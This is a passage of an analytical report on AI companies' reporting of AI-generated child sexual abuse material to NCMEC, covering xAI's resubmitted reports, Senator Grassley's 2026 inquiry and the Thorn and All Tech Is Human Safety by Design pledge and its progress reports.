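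The two sides agree that the reports were deficient, that they met, and that xAI then fixed the old reports. "All past reports" and "28,255 users" may also be consistent, because one user can generate several reports. Their accounts differ on how much pressure it took to get the reports fixed, and Fernández doesn't mention X Corp. NCMEC's version seems more complete, since it had little reason to invent an escalation and xAI had an obvious reason to leave one out. But without the date of NCMEC's first complaint, outsiders can't judge how promptly xAI responded.

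xAI was under other pressure at the time. It had opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025, and by January people around the world were objecting to sexualised fakes of real people, some of whom appeared to be children. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, covers the lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed over those images in November 2026 against several Musk companies, including SpaceXSI, as the AI business is now called. The resubmission was therefore finished in the middle of a scandal, and the scandal may have hurried it along.

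xAI filed more than 127,000 reports between January 1 and April 22, 2026, about three times its average daily rate for 2025. More abuse or better detection could explain the rise, and some of the total may be resubmissions from early January. The quality did improve. The Senate Judiciary Committee, summarising a letter from NCMEC in August, says xAI now includes image prompts when applicable and gives a location in "the majority of reports". That is more modest than Fernández's assurance that every 2026 report contained the "enhanced dataset".

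Some evidence also suggests that police are using the reports. Techdirt noted in July that police had arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because of X's reports to NCMEC.

### Grassley's inquiry

Grassley (2026) opened the inquiry with a March 2 letter asking NCMEC which companies it regularly had to contact about poor reports, what they had changed in response, and which data it most wanted, "such as IP addresses or GPS logs". He cited 440,419 AI-related reports in half a year as a sign that such cases were "skyrocketing", although he also cited Bloomberg's story about Amazon's training data.

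NCMEC answered on March 16 that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit but do not disclose that millions of those reports lack basic information. It said it had spent almost thirty years "attempting to persuade" companies to do better. It singled out eight companies that had together filed 81% of the year's reports: Meta, Amazon AI Services, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, xAI, Grindr and Roblox. Grassley's staff followed up with NCMEC on five days to check details, and on April 8 he wrote to all eight companies.

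Amazon and xAI replied on April 22. Meta replied on May 19 that it was "disappointed" by NCMEC's description of its reporting and that NCMEC had ignored more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024. NCMEC had told Grassley that Meta's reporting "has improved", but had not listed the improvements.

Meta also said that it and NCMEC had agreed in September 2025 on a new category for lower-priority sexual messages, whose reports NCMEC was supposed to mark as informational. In January 2026, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending those reports straight to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. Meta says fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%.

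If that figure is right, NCMEC caused a good part of the overload that police blamed on Meta. The figure doesn't address the complaint about quality, though, because where NCMEC sends a report doesn't affect how much information it contains.

Grassley published the replies on June 1, and on August 28 he announced that the investigation had worked. NCMEC had written to him that "each of the companies have constructively engaged" and that more of their reports were now actionable. The committee, borrowing NCMEC's phrase, added that all eight had taken "substantive measures" as a direct result of his oversight. In the passages the committee quotes, NCMEC says only that the improvements came "following" Grassley's outreach, not that the outreach caused them.

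### Did the inquiry cause the improvements?

Some of these changes happened too early to have resulted from Grassley's letters. The committee lists xAI's resubmission among the steps the company took "following Grassley's oversight", but xAI had finished it by January 10, seven weeks before Grassley wrote to NCMEC and three months before he wrote to xAI. In his April 8 letter to Elon Musk, Grassley (2026) relayed NCMEC's view that xAI "has improved".

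The committee made the same mistake with Meta. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, released with the replies, describes port numbers and last-known coordinates on Instagram reports as updates that Meta "is making" to address NCMEC's concerns. Meta's letter dates the port numbers to January 2025 and the coordinates to April 2025.

The inquiry's effect on Amazon is harder to judge, because Amazon didn't say in its letter when the human review began. Bloomberg's story had embarrassed the company in January, and Amazon promised then to publish data in March. NCMEC's annual report also mentions significant improvements from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in "the early months of 2026". The inquiry may well have sped up the retraction and the new checks, but Amazon had enough reason to act without it.

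TikTok's response is the best evidence that the inquiry had an effect. The company had given NCMEC no date for cutting irrelevant material from its reports, but in its reply to Grassley it promised several improvements within 60 days, and by August it was talking with NCMEC every two weeks. Grindr had refused an invitation to NCMEC's roundtable the previous November, but by August it had resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to redo another 54,000. Although some of Grindr's improvement came early in the year, a commitment that large from a company NCMEC had called "generally unresponsive" suggests that Grassley's letter helped.

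The inquiry probably prompted the companies that had been ignoring NCMEC to act, but the committee also claimed credit for work that others had already done. It is still unclear how much the reports have improved, because the committee's August summary gives no new percentages for reports with a usable location. NCMEC also had reasons to be generous, since it relies on the companies' cooperation and gets money from industry and the federal government.

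Invoke and Character Technologies are on NCMEC's public list of poor reporters for 2025, but they weren't among the eight companies that received letters. NCMEC didn't name either of them among the companies whose reports had improved by early 2026.

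## The 2024 Safety by Design principles of Thorn and All Tech Is Human

Amazon and Invoke, two of the AI companies that NCMEC named as poor reporters, had signed the Safety by Design principles, nine voluntary commitments that the US nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published in April 2024. By signing, the companies publicly promised to help stop people from using generative AI to make CSAM.

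Thorn, founded in 2012, builds software that finds CSAM and helps police identify victims. Its partner, All Tech Is Human, runs a network of people who work on responsible technology. In July 2023, the two organised a working group of AI company representatives, as they told the US standards agency NIST in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. In an interview for Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff credits the earlier idea of "safety by design" to Australia's online safety regulator and says the new principles add detail about generative AI and child abuse.

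The group's paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), lists 14 authors. Seven came from Thorn or All Tech Is Human, and seven came from companies, some of which signed the principles they helped write. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Stability AI and Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models.

The paper does not list NCMEC as an author or outside reviewer. The listed reviewers include staff of the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs the British hotline, and of the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, a separate organisation with a similar name. The list is not exhaustive, so NCMEC may have commented informally, but there is no public sign that it took part in the drafting. The paper mentions NCMEC mainly as a hotline, a source of hashes and a body that industry could consult later.

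### Who signed

On April 23, Thorn (2024) announced nine signatories: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic (which makes AI video effects for film studios), Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. In a version updated in July, Thorn (2024) added Amazon to the April group and reported that Invoke had since joined, bringing the total to eleven. Teleperformance, a contractor that moderates content for other companies, promised only to support its clients in meeting the principles.

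Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the developer Inflection helped write the paper but are not on Thorn's list of signatories. xAI and Character Technologies, the other two AI companies that NCMEC identified as poor reporters, are not on the list either. Some companies endorse the principles without signing them. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the video-generation company Runway takes an approach that "closely aligns" with the principles. This is a weaker commitment than signing, because signatories also agreed to publish their progress.

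### What the companies promised

The principles cover the development, deployment and maintenance of a model. The paper also recommends measures for each stage, and some signatories adopted these along with the principles.

During development, companies promise to avoid data sources known to carry CSAM, and to detect and remove any that gets through. Even without CSAM in its training data, an image model can combine what it learns from adult sexual content with what it learns from innocent pictures of children, so the paper advises developers of open-source models to keep those two kinds of material apart in training. Companies also promise to stress-test their models, but Meta told Thorn that federal law prohibits even attempting to create CSAM for a safety test. The paper suggests testing a model's relevant abilities separately instead. The last development principle concerns provenance,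 meaning watermarks or other hard-to-remove signals that identify an image as AI-made.

For the deployment stage, companies promise to guard their products against abusive prompts, uploads and outputs, and to let users report problems. They also promise to assess models before hosting them. The paper sorts image and video models by whether they can't produce AI-generated CSAM, can produce it on request, produce it unprompted, or were built for the purpose. A site that can't test every uploaded model should ask developers what safeguards they used and decide from the answers whether to host it.

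Maintenance includes reviewing models that are already online. Hosts should remove any optimised to make CSAM, and search engines should stop listing them. Thorn keeps a list of hashes of such models, so a host can block a known model much as it would a known image. The maintenance principle also covers "nudify" services. Companies also promise to invest in research and to fight CSAM on their platforms generally.

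#### The promise to report

Only one of the nine principles mentions reporting to the authorities. Under the training-data principle, companies are to "report any confirmed CSAM to the relevant authorities". Under the one on fighting CSAM on platforms, they are to "detect and remove" it, but the principle doesn't mention reporting. The principles don't name NCMEC, although an appendix lists it with the Australian, Canadian and British hotlines.

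The recommended measures go further and call for social platforms to report what they find. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a promise to use NCMEC's generative AI label when reporting.

This pledge partly overlaps with the legal duty under section 2258A. Signatories promised to look for CSAM, which the law does not require. The pledge also covers laboratories that may fall outside the law. A footnote in the paper advises those developers to consult lawyers and set their own policies according to risk. Unlike the law, the principles carry no penalty for violations.

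The word "confirmed" matters too. Amazon's million unchecked training-data matches were not what the signatories had agreed to send.

Like the law, the principles let each company decide what to include in a report. The paper mentions a common template for reporting AI-generated CSAM only as a future opportunity. The Tech Coalition has since produced one with NCMEC, and Meta says it uses the template.

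### The progress reports

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every signatory report quarterly. According to Portnoff, who wrote the third progress report, only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed. The other eight, including all the largest companies, agreed to report once a year.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), published in October 2025, was the first report to cover all eleven companies. It covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, link to material they had already published, or do both. They could also choose whether Thorn would publish an analysis of what they had left undone.

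| Companies | How they reported for the year | Thorn's analysis of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic | Survey, after earlier quarterly reports | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Survey | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google | Survey and link | No |
| Meta, OpenAI | Survey | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Link only | No |

The companies with the most users received the least scrutiny. Thorn did not audit the companies' answers, and some of the figures are inconsistent. In October 2024, Civitai said it had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM. Its total in the annual report, which should have been at least as high, was 380.

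#### What they measured

The reports show that two signatories treat the same conduct very differently. Civitai detected 338,292 prompts that broke its child-safety rules and sent NCMEC 191 reports about images from its generator. Civitai reports these images only after a human reviewer confirms that they are AI-generated CSAM. Invoke detected 3,302 such prompts and sent the same number of reports. Both approaches are compatible with the principles, but the companies' report counts can't sensibly be compared.

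Civitai also removed 282 models that could produce abusive material and restored 15 after changes. Google evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in child-safety tests in 2024, and reported more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that users had uploaded to its AI products that year. In 2025, it found and reported CSAM in data it was preparing for training. Metaphysic and Mistral reported no CSAM to NCMEC.

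OpenAI told Thorn that a person reviews every image and video its systems flag, including hash matches, to reduce the burden on police. This statement is more explicit than OpenAI's public policy.

#### What they left unfinished

Civitai had not begun comparing uploads with an outside list of known CSAM, a basic measure Thorn had asked for in July 2024. It also did not test new models before hosting them. It blamed a lack of automated tools and computing power, and hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025.

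Invoke could not detect CSAM that users uploaded or abusive images that its service generated, and relied on monitoring prompts. Metaphysic had put off regular stress-testing and, in October 2024, had reported no new progress because it was busy raising money.

Mistral said it had filtered all its training data, but Thorn noted that this meant a general nudity filter, which can miss CSAM. Mistral also hadn't confirmed what safeguards its image supplier, Black Forest Labs, had in place. Mistral was waiting for details of the EU's AI Act before settling its plans for stress-testing, provenance and child-safety documentation.

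In *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, Thorn concluded that hardly any openly released models carried durable provenance signals. It had yet to see meaningful safeguards against people using AI agents or coding tools to build nudify services. It also wanted reports to specify whether material was AI-generated, AI-altered or unaltered, and to include prompts where possible. Pfefferkorn had asked NCMEC for much the same detail.

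The summary counts "hundreds of thousands" of CyberTipline reports among the year's successes. Thorn doesn't break that number down, so it may include some of Amazon's false positives.

Filings continued into 2025, but it is less clear whether any followed. On its progress page, Thorn (2025) promises annual reports from "all companies who choose to participate", which is looser than the original commitment by every signatory. In May 2026, the newest report listed there was for the year to April 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to publish their own counts of reports to NCMEC, but these don't measure progress against the principles.

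### From pledge to standard

Thorn is also trying to turn the principles into a formal standard through IEEE, the engineering association whose standards include Wi-Fi. The IEEE Standards Association authorised the project, P3462, in March 2024, a month before the companies signed the principles. Michael Simpson of Thorn, who co-wrote the original paper and the annual report, chairs the working group. In September 2025, the group voted to send its draft to ballot.

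IEEE does not seem to have approved P3462 yet. In August 2026, IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed it as a project without an approval year. The board's lists of new standards approved in February, March, May and June 2026 do not include it either. If approved, P3462 would become a "recommended practice", which companies could ignore, but auditors would have an agreed text to check them against.

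In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the UK's AI Security Institute, that builds on the Safety by Design principles. Thorn also says its advice helped shape the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, including a requirement that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data.

### How the pledge held up

Invoke's case shows most clearly what signing the principles meant for reporting. Invoke told Thorn that its moderators made sure its CyberTipline reports of AI-generated CSAM supplied "all of the correct parameters", yet none of its 2025 reports gave NCMEC a usable location. Invoke may have meant only that it filled in the form correctly. But Thorn's published analysis of Invoke lists several missing safeguards and no problem with its reports. Thorn collected figures on how many reports Invoke sent, but not on whether police could use them.

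It is harder to judge whether Stability AI kept its pledge. By July 2026, it was a defendant in a class action alongside SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which had not signed the principles. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that new plaintiffs had joined the suit. They allege that people used the companies' AI tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Even if a court accepts those allegations, they would not necessarily show that Stability AI broke its pledge, because people were already running Stable Diffusion on their own computers before the company signed, and it could not recall those copies.

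A week after the launch, 404 Media called the pledge "a woefully inadequate response to the crisis this technology has created" in *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something*. It argued that the initiative let companies claim to be addressing the problem while they kept pursuing revenue from the technology behind it.

The first year supports much of this criticism. Thorn's accountability plan includes no penalties, and the original paper lists outside audits only as something companies "could" do. Mistral's decision to wait for the AI Act also suggests that binding law influenced its timetable more than the pledge did.

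Thorn responds that the pledge was only a first step. It argues that public progress reports let outsiders put pressure on companies, that a formal standard would allow independent audits, and that advice to lawmakers can lead to rules that work in practice. The companies made a related argument at the launch, where Google's Laurie Richardson said the initiative would help "standardize how we combat this material across the ecosystem".

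Civitai's changes offer some evidence for Thorn's view. In July 2024, Thorn listed the lack of checks on generated images among Civitai's gaps, and by January 2025 Civitai was scanning generated images. It had also banned nudify tools, which Thorn had asked it to act on. Publishing a company's gaps may well have helped, but Thorn did that for only four of the eleven companies. The pledge's effect on the larger companies is difficult to separate from work they were already doing. Google, for instance, had been giving other companies child-safety tools since 2014.

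#### Thorn's commercial interest

Thorn sells detection tools to some of the companies it assesses. Thorn's *2025 Impact Report* says 86 technology companies used its CSAM detection products. OpenAI uses Safer, Thorn's main product for companies, and Mistral used to. The 2024 paper lists Safer among a dozen tools for cleaning training data and notes that it endorses none of them. A later fact sheet for AI developers (Thorn, 2025) promotes Safer just below a link to the paper.

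There is no sign that this made Thorn lenient. OpenAI has no published analysis of its gaps, but neither do Google, Meta and Anthropic, because the analysis was optional for every company. The conflict of interest is more obvious in Thorn's advice that AI developers clean their training data with specialised CSAM tools, which are the kind of product Thorn sells. Mistral's reliance on a nudity filter shows why the advice is sensible nonetheless.
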